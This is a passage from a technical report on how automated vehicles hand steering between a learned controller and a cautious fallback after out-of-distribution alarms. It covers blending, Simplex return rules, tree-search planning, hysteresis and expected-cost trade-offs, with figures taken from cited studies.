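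Blending therefore helped two mediocre controllers correct each other's errors. But the published counts come from the track on which the car learned its weights, so they are weak evidence about OOD input. $W$ hardly ever fell below 0.8, which left the network with most of the control. If an unfamiliar image made the network steer 30 degrees to the left on a straight, a weight of 0.95 would leave 28.5 degrees in the command. The learned weights also didn't shift when the two controllers disagreed. When the vision-based controller steered fully right and the network steered straight ahead, $W$ stayed at 0.95 and the car turned by 1.5 degrees.

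The lane detector supplies both the second steering command and the reward, so its failure can affect both. It failed when strong light reflected off the track, so the researchers controlled the lighting. They recommend the method only for systems that can tolerate an occasional breach of a limit, such as a wheel crossing the line.

After deciding to switch, a decision manager could still use blending to reduce the jolt passengers feel, by lowering $W$ from 1 to 0 over, say, half a second. At 50 km/h, the car would travel about 7 metres in that time with the suspect controller still contributing to the steering. That may be acceptable after an alarm on an empty road, but not when a collision is close.

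### When the average is worse than either command

Blending relies on any command between two safe commands also being safe. Suppose a parked car blocks the middle of a wide road. One controller would pass 2 metres to the left of its centre and the other 2 metres to the right, and the vehicles collide if their centres are less than 1.9 metres apart sideways. If blending the commands also blends the paths, and the left-passing controller has weight $W$, the car ends up $2W - 2(1-W) = 4W - 2$ metres to the left. With equal weights, it drives straight into the parked car. At $W = 0.8$ it is 1.2 metres to the side and still hits it. The car gets past only if $W$ is at least 0.975 or at most 0.025, and a gradual change from one controller to the other passes through all the unsafe values in between.

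Averaging speed commands can fail in the same way. If one controller brakes for an amber light and the other accelerates to clear the junction, the average may leave the car in the middle of the junction when the light turns red. The manager can guard against this by blending only when both controllers have planned the same manoeuvre, or by checking the blended path for collisions before using it. If it can do neither, switching abruptly is safer than blending.

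*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the driving between controllers instead of averaging their commands. It combines a trained driving model with a library of planners, called skills, for manoeuvres such as merging or passing an obstacle. A vision-language model proposes when to use a skill, so the system doesn't depend on an OOD alarm. Steering and speed are controlled separately, each by only one source at a time. In one simulated merge, the driving model braked fully although the car needed to join the traffic. The skill took over the speed while the driving model kept steering.

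On 62 simulated routes, the model alone succeeded on 39, a version in which the skill took over the whole car on 41, and the complete system, which can hand over path and speed separately, on 60. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of splitting control, because the whole-car version also used a simple rule-based planner whenever a skill supplied no path. Splitting also creates a hazard, since a path that is safe at 20 km/h may be too tight at 50 km/h, so the system checks that the selected path and speed are compatible. After an OOD alarm, a split is useful when the suspect input affects only the path or only the speed. If glare hides the lane markings, handing over only the speed would not solve the problem, because the camera network would still be steering.

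### Cautious rules for the return

Luo and colleagues point out that in many Simplex designs, the safety controller keeps control permanently after a forward switch. This is acceptable for a fault that needs repair, but it would make a car drive slowly for the rest of its trip after a single rain shower.

Two earlier designs, SOTER (2019) and Black-Box Simplex (2022), use reachable sets to decide when control can return. According to Luo and colleagues, SOTER checks whether the system would be safe in the near future whichever controller was running. If $\mathcal{R}_P$ and $\mathcal{R}_S$ are the sets of states that the car could reach under the performant controller and the safety controller, control returns only when

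$$\mathcal{R}_P \cup \mathcal{R}_S \subseteq \mathcal{X}_{\text{safe}}.$$

Black-Box Simplex also uses reachability to decide when to hand control back. Its main purpose is to replace advance verification of the safety controller with extensive runtime checks.

Such a rule gives a strong guarantee for a short time if the model of the car and its surroundings is right, but it can be so strict that control seldom returns to the learned controller. Suppose a car has 0.8 metres to spare on each side of its lane, and the analysis has to allow for any steering command the learned controller might issue. At a sideways acceleration of 6 m/s², the car could leave its lane in about half a second, so a check that looked one second ahead would never allow control to return on an ordinary road. Assuming that the controller will behave reasonably reduces the range of motions the check has to allow for,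 but an OOD alarm is a reason to doubt that assumption.

Reachability also doesn't show whether the return is worthwhile. A gap in the rain may last long enough to pass a two-second check but end before the car benefits from switching back.

### Planning the return by tree search

Dynamic Simplex, the method of Luo and colleagues, models the return of control as a decision about the next few road segments. It uses a semi-Markov decision process, a model of decisions with partly random outcomes. The model specifies the possible states and actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the rewards, and how long each move takes. Moves come when something happens, such as a change in the weather, rather than at fixed intervals as in an ordinary Markov decision process, and the waiting time can depend on the car's speed.

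The reward is the one-step score from the forward switch, minus a penalty for switching often. With the weights that the researchers chose, it is

$$R = \lambda_p - \lambda_f - 0.5\,\lambda_c, \qquad \lambda_c = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \omega \le 1 \\ \omega/m & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\omega$ counts the switches so far and $m$ is the largest number of switches possible within the planning period. Each switch raises $\omega$, so it makes every later step of the simulated future a little less attractive.

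The number of possible futures is far too large to examine them all. The planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples many futures at random and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. Suppose heavy rain has led to a forward switch and the rain now eases, which triggers a search:

1. The search starts from the present state. The autopilot is driving in light rain, all cameras work, the OOD alarm is off and $\omega = 1$.
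2. It picks an action, either to keep the autopilot or to return control. It picks the one with the higher value of $Q(s,a) + \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\ln N(s)/N(s,a)}$, where $Q$ is the action's average result so far, $N(s)$ the number of visits to this state and $N(s,a)$ the number of times the search has tried the action there. The second term favours actions that it has seldom tried.
3. It works out what happens next. Say the next road segment begins in 120 metres. The learned controller would drive at 10 metres per second and get there in 12 seconds, while the autopilot would drive at 6 and need 20. The models also sample when a camera might fail and when the alarm might come on again, and the next weather update is due in 15 seconds. The earliest event determines the next state, so here it is the new segment if control returns and the weather update if it doesn't.
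4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it reaches a state that it hasn't visited before. From there it chooses actions at random until the car would have finished the next three segments.
5. It adds up the rewards, multiplying by 0.9 for each further event so that distant ones count less, and updates the averages along the route it took through the tree.
6. After 500 such simulations, the search has tried the better first action more often than the other, and the manager chooses that one.

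A calculation shows what this adds to a one-step comparison. Suppose that, before the penalty, the learned controller scores 0.80 in light rain and 0.40 in heavy rain, and the autopilot scores 0.58 in both. Let $m = 6$, and count only the present step and the next two events.

| Decision now | Rain stays light | Heavy rain comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Return control; take it away again if heavy rain comes | 1.88 | 1.44 |
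| Wait for one event; return control if the rain is still light | 1.81 | 1.57 |

A one-step rule would compare 0.80 with 0.58 and return control at once. Under the longer calculation, returning control immediately is better only if the chance of heavy rain is below about 35%, because waiting loses little and avoids two needless switches.

In the tests, looking ahead usually reduced switching. Luo and colleagues compared the planner with a version that used the one-step score in both directions. On their four test tracks, the planner returned control an average of 0.7 to 3.0 times per run, compared with 1.5 to 4.7 times for the one-step version. But when a camera failed permanently, the planner returned control more often than the one-step version on two of the tracks.

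The planner's decisions depend on the accuracy of its forecasts. The researchers varied the simulator's weather at random and used a weather model for the search that was random in the same way, so the planner in effect had the right forecast model, which a car on a real road would not have. The researchers acknowledge that the method isn't verifiable. The search converges on the best action given enough time, but only for the modelled world. One remedy would be to return control only when the search favours it and a reachability check finds no danger.

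### How long the search may take

More simulations improve the decision but take longer. Luo and colleagues measured this trade-off on a desktop computer with a 16-core processor and four graphics cards. The last column of the table, added for this report, shows how far a car at 50 km/h would travel during the search.

| Simulations per decision | Average time | Infraction score | Switches | Distance at 50 km/h |
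|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 s | 0.95 | 6.25 | 5 m |
| 500 | 0.94 s | 1 | 5.42 | 13 m |
| 1,000 | 1.64 s | 1 | 5.00 | 23 m |
| 2,000 | 3.00 s | 1 | 3.33 | 42 m |

The infraction score is 1 when the car finishes its route without a collision. Half of the score is for completing the route, a quarter is for avoiding other vehicles, and a quarter is for avoiding other objects. The average would be 0.95 if, for instance, one run in five included a collision with another vehicle. Increasing the number of simulations from 100 to 500 eliminated these failures. Running more than 500 reduced the number of switches but didn't shorten the trips, so the researchers chose 500.

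A forward switch couldn't wait for such a search. The β-VAE detector already takes about a second to raise an alarm, and with another 0.94 seconds for the search, a car at 50 km/h would travel more than 26 metres in all under a controller that might be failing. During the return switch, the fallback drives while the search runs, so a late decision delays the car without making it less safe. Luo and colleagues therefore use a quick one-step rule for the forward switch and a slow search for the return.

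The argument holds only if the fallback can go on driving safely. A car stopped in a motorway lane is in danger while it waits, so a quick decision to move off may be as urgent as the original switch. The search's answer can also be out of date when it arrives, because the search doesn't restart when a pedestrian steps into the road. A check of the immediate surroundings just before the handover would be sensible.

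### Where the return may happen

Dynamic Simplex also restricts where control can return, since a well-timed return can still happen in a bad place. Its road rules allow the return on main roads, overpasses and motorways but not at junctions, on roundabouts or during a lane change. The forward switch has no such restriction, because a dangerous controller must be replaced wherever the car is.

Luo and colleagues tested the planner with and without these rules, with 30 runs on each track. On three of the tracks, the rules made little difference. On the motorway track, the car completed every run with the rules and failed to complete four without them. If the rules had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in nine, so the result is at most weak evidence that the rules help.

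Oddly, the effect also appeared on a motorway, where the rules permit a return almost everywhere. The researchers suspect that speed was the cause. Both controllers drive faster on the motorway, and the version without rules also didn't adjust speed before a switch. If they are right, the experiment supports matching speed at the changeover but gives little evidence for banning switches at junctions. The ban still seems wise, since two controllers may be at different stages of the same turn.

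### A trial before the handover

When a traffic skill such as merging has finished, Huang and colleagues' system tests whether the learned controller is ready to take over again, which neither reachability nor tree search does. The system first projects the car's motion two seconds ahead for braking, holding speed and accelerating, and looks for conflicts with other traffic. It also checks that the gaps to the vehicles in front and behind are long enough. When both vehicles are travelling at 10 metres per second, the required gap is 13.7 metres.

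Another check compares the car's speed with the highest speed the model accepts. In one simulated merge, the skill had brought the car to 10.91 metres per second, above the model's limit of 9.72, and the model output full braking. An immediate handover would have made the car brake hard in moving traffic. The skill kept control for another 0.4 seconds, until all the checks passed. The same speed mismatch occurs in a forward switch, except that here the learned controller is the one that can't handle the speed.

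The system then runs a trial of up to two seconds, in which the model drives but the skill stays responsible for the manoeuvre and can take control back. The trial succeeds if the car makes progress or has a good reason to wait, such as a vehicle in its way. The system with checks and trial succeeded on 60 of the 62 routes and had no collisions with other vehicles. A version that handed over directly succeeded on 55 and had four such collisions. Each version ran only once per route, and the developers had also used the benchmark to improve the system.

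A trial of this length can reveal unnecessary braking, but not errors that would appear only later, such as on a wet bend. After an OOD alarm, the manager could gather more evidence by running the learned controller in shadow mode for longer than the warm-up requires. If the learned controller's commands still fluctuate while the fallback drives steadily, it isn't ready to take back control. Some disagreement between the two is normal, though, because a cautious fallback brakes earlier and drives more slowly.

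### Preventing rapid switching

When a detector's score hovers around its threshold, a manager that obeys every change switches back and forth. Suppose a detector reports these scores once a second, and the manager makes the forward switch whenever the score exceeds 100:

92, 104, 97, 103, 96, 108, 98, 101, 93, 85, 72, 66

How often control changes hands depends on the rule for the return:

| Control returns | Seconds with the fallback driving | Switches |
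|---|---|---|
| At the first score of 100 or less | 2, 4, 6 and 8 | 8 |
| Likewise, but no sooner than three seconds after the forward switch | 2 to 4 and 6 to 8 | 4 |
| When the score falls below 80 | 2 to 10 | 2 |
| After three scores in a row of 100 or less | 2 to 10 | 2 |

Using separate thresholds for the two directions is called hysteresis. Home thermostats use it to keep the boiler from turning on and off with every small temperature change. A three-second minimum stay with the fallback works less well on this sequence because it can end during a brief dip in the score. Requiring several low scores in a row prevents a switch back during such a dip. None of these rules delays the switch to the fallback, but the two that prevent all needless switches keep the fallback in control for nine seconds instead of four.

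*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* uses simulations to set a dwell time, the minimum time the safety controller stays in control. Its vehicle is a delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its planned path. The researchers ran 1.19 million simulations in which the safety controller started from a wrong position or heading, and recorded how long it took to settle within 10 centimetres of the path. They set the dwell time to 12.45 seconds, the longest settling time among the starting states in which the manager relies on that controller. The manager hands control back once the dwell time has passed and the robot is in the safe region. The dwell time prevents instability from frequent switching, which can keep the robot from settling even when each controller is stable on its own.

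The dwell time slowed the robot on a track with right-angled turns every 7.5 to 10 metres. The learned controller alone averaged 0.730 metres per second but strayed as far as 1.375 metres from the path. With the safety controller and the dwell time, the robot strayed at most 0.708 metres but averaged only 0.492 metres per second, almost the same as the safety controller alone (0.490). At that speed the robot reaches a new turn every 15 to 20 seconds, so the 12.45-second wait after each forward switch lasts for most of the straight. The researchers suggest constraining the average time between switches instead, which would allow some quick returns.

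Huang and colleagues use much shorter times for a switch between two controllers that follow a given path. The usual one is a PID controller. If it follows the path badly, a small neural network replaces it, so the learned controller is the substitute here, the reverse of the Simplex arrangement. The trigger is the tracking error and not an OOD alarm:

$$\epsilon = \max\left\{\frac{|e_y|}{0.5\ \text{m}},\; \frac{|e_\psi|}{15^\circ},\; \frac{|e_v|}{2.5\ \text{m/s}}\right\},$$

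where $e_y$ is the car's sideways distance from the path, $e_\psi$ its error in heading and $e_v$ its error in speed. The system ignores the first two when the car is almost stationary, and the third when the target speed has just changed or the error is already shrinking. If $\epsilon$ stays above 1 for 0.3 seconds, the network takes over. The PID controller returns when $\epsilon$ has stayed below 0.5 for 0.5 seconds. A car that is 60 centimetres off its path therefore triggers the switch, and it has to get within 25 centimetres before the switch back. The network may drive for at most 3 seconds at a time, and a cooldown of 1 second limits repeated switching.

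Huang and colleagues didn't test these values (two thresholds, two waiting times and a cooldown) separately from the rest of the system. The values also suit a signal that changes within fractions of a second. Heavy rain can last for many minutes with short breaks, so half a second of acceptable images would be far too little evidence that it has passed. The 3-second limit would be dangerous after an OOD alarm, because it would return control to the learned controller during the storm.

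The right waiting time also depends on how quickly the alarm clears. The β-VAE detector adds up evidence for as long as the unfamiliar input continues, and the sum has to fall again before the alarm clears. With the p-values assumed earlier (0.005 in heavy rain and 0.5 otherwise), the sum grows by about 36 per frame in the rain and shrinks by about 16 per frame afterwards. Ten seconds of heavy rain would then keep the alarm on for roughly 20 seconds after the rain stopped, unless the software capped or reset the sum. After a long storm, a manager that used this detector would need no further waiting time, and the car might drive for many minutes on a dry road before the learned controller took over again.

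## What cautious and performant fallbacks cost

A fallback that stays in control long after the rain has stopped delays the passengers, but letting the learned controller drive in the rain may cause an accident. To compare the two, a decision manager has to measure delays and accidents in the same unit.

### Choosing the lowest expected cost

Risk managers multiply the size of a possible loss by its likelihood, and *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) suggests that automated vehicles could make everyday choices this way. Its example, from a 2015 patent, is a car waiting at a junction behind a large truck. Moving into the left lane would give the car a better view of the traffic signal, but its sensors might miss a vehicle in the blind spot. The move makes sense only if the better view is worth more than the small risk of a collision.

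After an OOD alarm, the options are the controllers and manoeuvres that the car has available. The expected cost of option $a$ is

$$J(a) = P(\text{crash}\,|\,a)\cdot C_{\text{crash}} + C_{\text{delay}}(a),$$

and the manager chooses the option with the lowest $J$. If a crash costs 1, a delay cost of 0.01 means that the delay is a hundredth as bad as a crash.

The numbers in the following example are invented. Divide a car's driving time into short, equal windows, and suppose that 0.1% of them contain a hazardous OOD condition, meaning one that could make the learned controller crash. The detector raises an alarm in 95% of the hazardous windows and in 2% of the others. In 100,000 windows it would raise 95 real alarms and 1,998 false ones, so the probability that an alarm is real is

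$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.02 \times 0.999} = 0.045.$$

If the learned controller crashes in 30% of the real cases, leaving it in charge after an alarm costs $0.30 \times 0.0454 = 0.0136$. The car could also stop, or hand over to a slower rule-based stack:

| Option after an alarm | Crash probability | Delay cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller continues | 0.0136 | 0 | 0.0136 |
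| Stop | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| Slower rule-based stack | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.006 |

The stack has the lower total cost. But the cause of the alarm may also impair the stack, as spray on a shared camera would. If this raises the stack's crash probability to 0.05, its total cost becomes 0.051, and stopping is better. This is an extreme case, because real alarms are so few that the stack would have to crash in every one of them. But stopping is better whenever the stack's crash probability exceeds 0.010, so a moderate common-cause failure is enough to change the decision.

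### Why most alarms are false

In the example, the detector catches 95% of hazards, but only 4.5% of its alarms are correct. Harmless windows outnumber hazardous ones by 999 to 1, so a small error rate on the harmless ones produces nearly all the alarms. People who expect a higher figure are committing the base rate fallacy, in which they look at the detector's accuracy and forget how rare the event is. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) describes this fallacy in the monitoring of buildings and bridges.

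The best option depends on the base rate, which varies with the weather and the place. If the fallbacks crash only in real cases, then by the figures above the stack crashes in 11% of those cases and a stopping car in 2.2%.

| Hazardous windows | Chance that an alarm is real | Continue | Stack | Stop | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.0014 | 0.0015 | 0.0101 | Continue |
| 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.0136 | 0.0060 | 0.0110 | Stack |
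| 1% | 32% | 0.0973 | 0.0367 | 0.0171 | Stop |

The same alarm from the same detector can therefore justify three different responses, depending on the base rate of hazards. With these costs, the stack is best when between about 0.011% and 0.24% of windows are hazardous. A manager that used a higher base rate at night or in a storm would make better decisions than one with a single fixed value.

Each alarm multiplies the odds of a hazard by $0.95/0.02 = 47.5$, so a second alarm in the next window would raise the probability from 4.5% to 69%, and stopping would then have the lowest expected loss. This supports slowing down at the first alarm and stopping if it persists. However, the second alarm adds very little evidence if the same harmless but unfamiliar street triggered both.

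### How many false alarms a fallback can afford

Let $p$ be the share of hazardous windows, $d$ the share of hazards that the detector catches, $G$ the saving when the manager acts on a real alarm and $L$ the loss when it acts on a false one. Acting on alarms is cheaper than ignoring them if the false-alarm rate is below

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,G}{L}.$$

In the example, stopping saves $0.30 - 0.022 - 0.010 = 0.268$ in a real case and wastes 0.010 in a false one, so $f^*$ is about 2.5%. The stack saves less in a real case (0.189) but wastes only 0.001 in a false one, so its $f^*$ is about 18%. A milder fallback lets a developer use a much less accurate detector.

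*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar limit for simulated robot arms that restart a task after an alarm. The two control networks in its main tests failed in roughly one attempt in eight. Even if a detector recognised every failure at the first step, restarting would be worthwhile only if the detector raised false alarms on at most 2.0 to 3.3% of successful attempts. One real monitor, tuned for a 5% false-alarm rate, reached about 7% on new attempts, and acting on its alarms gave worse results than ignoring them.

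The usual measures of detection and timing didn't reveal this problem. They favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but acting on the alarms didn't result in a lower penalty than never intervening in any of 15 tests. The penalty counted only time and restarts. Responding to the same alarms with a short scripted recovery movement instead of a restart reduced the extra penalty by a factor of 3 to 13. A car crash is far worse than a restart, which would raise the acceptable false-alarm rate, but road hazards are also far rarer than one in eight, which would lower it.

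The false-alarm rate can also be far higher than a developer expects, because ordinary OOD detectors react to harmless novelty. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) tested a shift that had no effect on the robot's task and found that two standard detectors classified 100% and 98.6% of the test sets as OOD. A detector that looked for a drop in the robot's performance classified only 0.1% as OOD. If a car's detector raised an alarm in every window on an unfamiliar but harmless street, the alarms would contain no information, and the manager's best choice would be to leave the learned controller in control.

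Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for monitors: the safety gained, the hazard that remains, and the availability cost, which is the performance lost to the monitor. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* applies them to camera-based aircraft landing. About 20% of the test images caused errors in the network. Three kinds of monitor together correctly rejected about half of these, at an availability cost of about 0.3. If both quantities count images, the monitors prevent one error for every three units of availability lost. That trade-off may be good for a landing aircraft, but it would be poor for a car that stopped every time a monitor rejected an image.

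### The numbers nobody has

The false-alarm rate is the easiest input to measure, because developers have plenty of ordinary driving data. They can also measure the delay, which for a full stop includes the time needed to start moving again. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, point out that the standard ISO 23793-1 always requires human interaction before a car resumes driving from a minimal risk condition, so a five-second alarm could leave the car waiting for a remote operator.

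The base rate and the detection rate are harder to estimate. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) notes that developers can't collect in advance the kinds of OOD data a system will encounter, and cites a benchmark in which detectors accepted between 60% and 96% of OOD inputs as normal. If a car's detector missed 60% of hazards, the learned controller would stay in control during those hazards, and a better fallback wouldn't help.

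The crash probability of each option is probably the hardest value to know, because it depends on how the controller behaves in conditions for which, by definition, there is little or no data. Developers also have to decide how bad a crash is. Treating a delay as one hundredth as bad as a crash is plausible for a scraped bumper but absurd for a death.

Motro, Ghosh and Bhat (2017), in *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection*, show how much a wrong estimate can cost in a simpler version of the problem. If a missed collision costs $R_{FN}$ and a false alarm costs $R_{FP}$, the cheapest rule raises an alarm when the collision probability exceeds

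$$c = \frac{R_{FP}}{R_{FN}+R_{FP}}.$$

If a missed collision is ten times as costly as a false alarm, the cut-off is 9%; if it is 100 times as costly, the cut-off is about 1%. If the estimated probability is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, the expected extra cost is at most $\varepsilon(R_{FN}+R_{FP})$. At the 100-to-1 ratio, an error of two percentage points can therefore add up to about 2% of the cost of a missed collision, or twice the cost of a false alarm. The model assigns no cost to correct alarms, which assumes that the fallback always prevents the collision. If the fallback can fail, the manager must also estimate the probability of failure, and that estimate can be wrong too.

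### Five ways to drive the same tracks

Luo and colleagues compared cautious and bold policies in CARLA. They tested each controller on its own and three ways of switching between them. One-way switching never returns control to the learned controller. Short-sighted two-way switching uses the one-step score in both directions, while planned two-way switching uses their tree search for the return to the learned controller. Each policy drove each of four tracks 30 times in varied weather. The table shows the median time, with the number of failed runs in brackets.

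| Policy | Track 1, city centre | Track 2, suburb | Track 3, motorway | Track 4, tunnel and city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | none finished (30) | 92 s (1) | 291 s (1) | 85 s (0) |
| Safety controller | 253 s (0) | none finished (30) | 607 s (0) | 186 s (0) |
| One-way switching | 251 s (0) | none finished (30) | 565 s (1) | 146 s (0) |
| Short-sighted two-way | 129 s (2) | 108 s (0) | 427 s (1) | 117 s (0) |
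| Planned two-way | 152 s (1) | 111 s (0) | 362 s (0) | 106 s (0) |

On the motorway, the results look like a straightforward trade-off between speed and safety. The safety controller took twice as long as the learned one, and planned switching recovered most of the lost time. But the learned controller had a median infraction score of only 0.75.

The suburban track is an exception to this pattern, because the safety controller and one-way switching both failed all 30 runs there, while the learned controller failed only one. Luo and colleagues nevertheless call one-way switching the safest of the switching policies, which their own figure contradicts. They don't explain the failures beyond calling the safety controller erratic. Its median infraction score of 0.58 could come from a car that covered two-thirds of the route and hit something, or from one that got stuck after a sixth of the route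 without hitting anything. The two-way policies used the same safety controller but finished every run, presumably because they had returned control to the learned controller before the place where the safety controller failed.

Thirty runs on the city-centre track are too few to show whether planned or one-way switching is safer. Planned switching was 99 seconds faster per run but failed once. If the observed failure rates were the true ones, the expected-cost rule would favour one-way switching whenever a failure is worse than a 49-minute delay (99 seconds over 30 runs), as a serious crash certainly is. But a policy with no failures in 30 runs could still have a true failure rate of almost 10%.

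The differences are larger when a camera fails. Luo and colleagues repeated the tests with the centre camera blocked, either permanently or at intervals that depended on the weather. Added up over the four tracks, the failed runs out of 120 are:

| Policy | No fault | Intermittent blockage | Permanent blockage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | 32 | 34 | 72 |
| Safety controller | 30 | 30 | 30 |
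| One-way switching | 31 | 30 | 31 |
| Short-sighted two-way | 3 | 21 | 33 |
| Planned two-way | 1 | 3 | 6 |

All the safety controller's failures happened on the suburban track. The short-sighted policy did nearly as well as the planned one when the cameras worked, but much worse when they didn't. On the motorway with a permanent blockage, the short-sighted policy finished in 433 seconds but failed eight runs, while the planned policy took 492 seconds and failed none. A bold policy can therefore seem to have almost no drawbacks in good conditions. The times need some care because the printed medians for track 4 are identical to a hundredth of a second in all three conditions, so the labels may have been copied from one chart to another.

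### The price of a crash

In Luo and colleagues' score, $\alpha_1$ weights speed, $\alpha_2$ weights collision likelihood, and $\alpha_3$ sets the penalty for switching. The first two determine how much a crash counts relative to speed. The researchers tested 25 combinations, holding $\alpha_2$ at 1 because they considered it unsafe to tune and varying the other two between 0 and 1.

Small values of $\alpha_1$ generally gave longer travel times, and raising $\alpha_3$ gradually reduced the number of switches. The fastest setting had full weight on speed and no switching penalty, but it led to failures or collisions. With no weight on speed and the full switching penalty, the car was much slower. Luo and colleagues present these results in a radar chart without numbers, so readers can't tell how many more collisions would come with a given gain in speed.

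Holding $\alpha_2$ at 1 doesn't hold caution constant either, since raising $\alpha_1$ from 0.25 to 1 cuts the weight of a crash relative to speed to a quarter of what it was. The six settings highlighted in the chart are all multiples of 0.25. If the other 19 are too, then apart from settings that ignore speed altogether, the largest crash penalty the researchers tested was four times the reward for going from zero to full speed. Any sensible penalty for a real crash would be larger than that but still give speed some weight.

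### When a delay ends the mission

The harm from a delay can stay small until a deadline and then jump. Suppose a passenger has 15 minutes to catch a train 10 kilometres away. The learned controller drives at 50 km/h and the fallback at 30 km/h, so each kilometre under the fallback adds 48 seconds. The passenger will miss the train if the fallback drives more than 3.75 kilometres.

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, add this kind of limit to the switching rule. A mission consists of checkpoints to visit, a goal, restricted areas to avoid and a remaining budget. Before the car carries out a command, the monitor predicts the next few states and accepts the command only if

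$$(\hat{x}_{t+k}, \hat{z}_{t+k}) \in \mathcal{S}_p \cap \mathcal{S}_m, \qquad k = 1,\dots,H.$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the car's predicted state and $\hat{z}$ its predicted progress. $\mathcal{S}_p$ contains the states safe from collisions and road edges, and $\mathcal{S}_m$ contains the states from which the car can still complete the mission. If any prediction falls outside its set, a fallback slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

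The tests used a simple motorway simulator with deliberate faults in the high-level commands, such as skipping a checkpoint or entering a restricted area. Each method drove 108 runs.

| Check | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Mission rules, present state only | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
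| Safety and mission, looking ahead | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

A conventional Simplex monitor can't detect these faults, because a car that drives past its checkpoint is still driving safely. The monitor that checked only the present state detected many of them and fell back often, but too late to save any missions. In a smaller test where a learned controller issued the commands, looking ahead raised the success rate from 28% to 75%.

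On runs without faults, the monitor wrongly rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands, depending on how many steps ahead it checked. Tsai and Hariri recommend four steps, although eight gave fewer false rejections and a slightly higher success rate. The fault-free results appear to come from only six runs per setting, which is too few to show which setting is better.

In all 30 runs that still failed, the monitor had activated the fallback, but the fallback was inadequate. 24 of those runs included a driving-safety failure. The monitor doesn't check whether the fallback can complete the mission, so it may replace a command that wastes time with a slow manoeuvre that wastes more. None of the faults came from OOD input, so these tests don't show how an OOD alarm should affect the decision.

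### Guaranteeing the new controller a share of the driving

Designers can also require a manager to use the performant controller for some minimum share of the time. Kloos and Majumdar (2013) study this requirement in *Supervisor Synthesis for Controller Upgrades* for the kind of upgrade Simplex was designed for, in which a trusted old controller backs up a new one.

Their supervisor makes the forward switch when a safety rule requires it and then counts control steps to decide when to return. To avoid the instability that frequent switching can cause, it limits the number of switches in any period from $t_1$ to $t_2$ to

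$$N(t_1,t_2) \le N_0 + \frac{t_2-t_1}{\tau_a},$$

where $\tau_a$ is the average time required between switches and $N_0$ allows a few quick ones. With control steps of length $\tau_s$, the old controller never needs to stay for more than $2\lceil \tau_a/\tau_s\rceil - 1$ steps. This cap on the wait gives the new controller a guaranteed minimum share. An adaptive version shortens the wait after the new controller has had a long run. If $\tau_a$ were 10 seconds, a run of 2 seconds would lead to a wait of roughly 18, but after a run of a minute control could return almost at once.

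How useful the guarantee is depends on the plant. In one example, the wait could last 89 steps and the safety rule removed the preferred new controller after at most seven, so it drove only 6% of the time. Switching back to it as soon as possible raised its share to 75%, but the plant became unstable. In the other example, a bicycle's steering, the wait was at most 53 milliseconds and disturbances came every 0.2 to 1 second. The preferred controller drove 71 to 82% of the time, which was more than 99% of the time it was safe to use.

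For a car, the guarantee rests on the doubtful assumption that the new controller can drive safely for at least one step after every wait. This is false for a learned controller in an hour-long storm. A car's manager could start counting when the alarm clears, but then a long storm would leave no guaranteed share. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews gatekeeper, a method that avoids a quota. It computes the longest time the performant controller could continue and still leave the backup a certified safe path, and keeps that controller in charge as long as this time is above zero.

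### The case for strict caution

Many safety engineers would object to putting a crash and a delay on one scale, because a death can't be reversed and lost time can usually be made up. The rule also needs crash probabilities, which are least reliable when an OOD alarm is correct. A manager using a bad estimate may risk a fatal crash to avoid a minute's delay.

The alternative is to treat safety as a constraint, so that saving time can never justify a violation. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines the best switching rule as the one with the highest reward among those that guarantee safety, and proves that such a rule needs only the current state as input. Strict caution also sometimes has little downside. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of lift doors, which should almost never miss a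 person in the way but may reopen for no reason, since passengers can nearly always take the stairs.

Kröger and Brettin warn that stopping in traffic may not be safe, as does *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026). This risk matters even if delay is ignored. In the worked example, stopping then has a loss of 0.001 and the stack 0.005, which clearly favors stopping. But more than 95% of those stops follow false alarms, and if more than about 0.4% of the unnecessary stops led to a rear-end collision, the stack would be the safer choice. False alarms also erode trust. Pilots came to accept Auto GCAS, a system that automatically steers fighter aircraft away from the ground, only because its designers kept unnecessary interventions very rare.

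Uncertainty about crash probabilities is a good reason for caution, but the fallback's crash probability is uncertain too. Suppose developers know only that the stack would crash in 5 to 40% of real cases and a stopping car in 2 to 10%. With the original delay costs, the expected cost is between 0.003 and 0.019 for the stack and between 0.011 and 0.015 for stopping. A developer who plans for the worst case would choose stopping, while one who uses the middle of each range would choose the stack. Planning for the worst case is easier to defend when someone could die, provided that the developer also considers the worst case for stopping.

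The constraint works well where someone has proved that the fallback can keep the car safe, such as inside a recoverable region computed for a dry road. There, the manager can safely choose a controller based on speed and comfort. Outside that region, or when the alarm casts doubt on the proof's assumptions, no option is guaranteed to be safe, so the manager's choice implies a comparison of risks even if its designers never specified one.

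## What vehicles on public roads do

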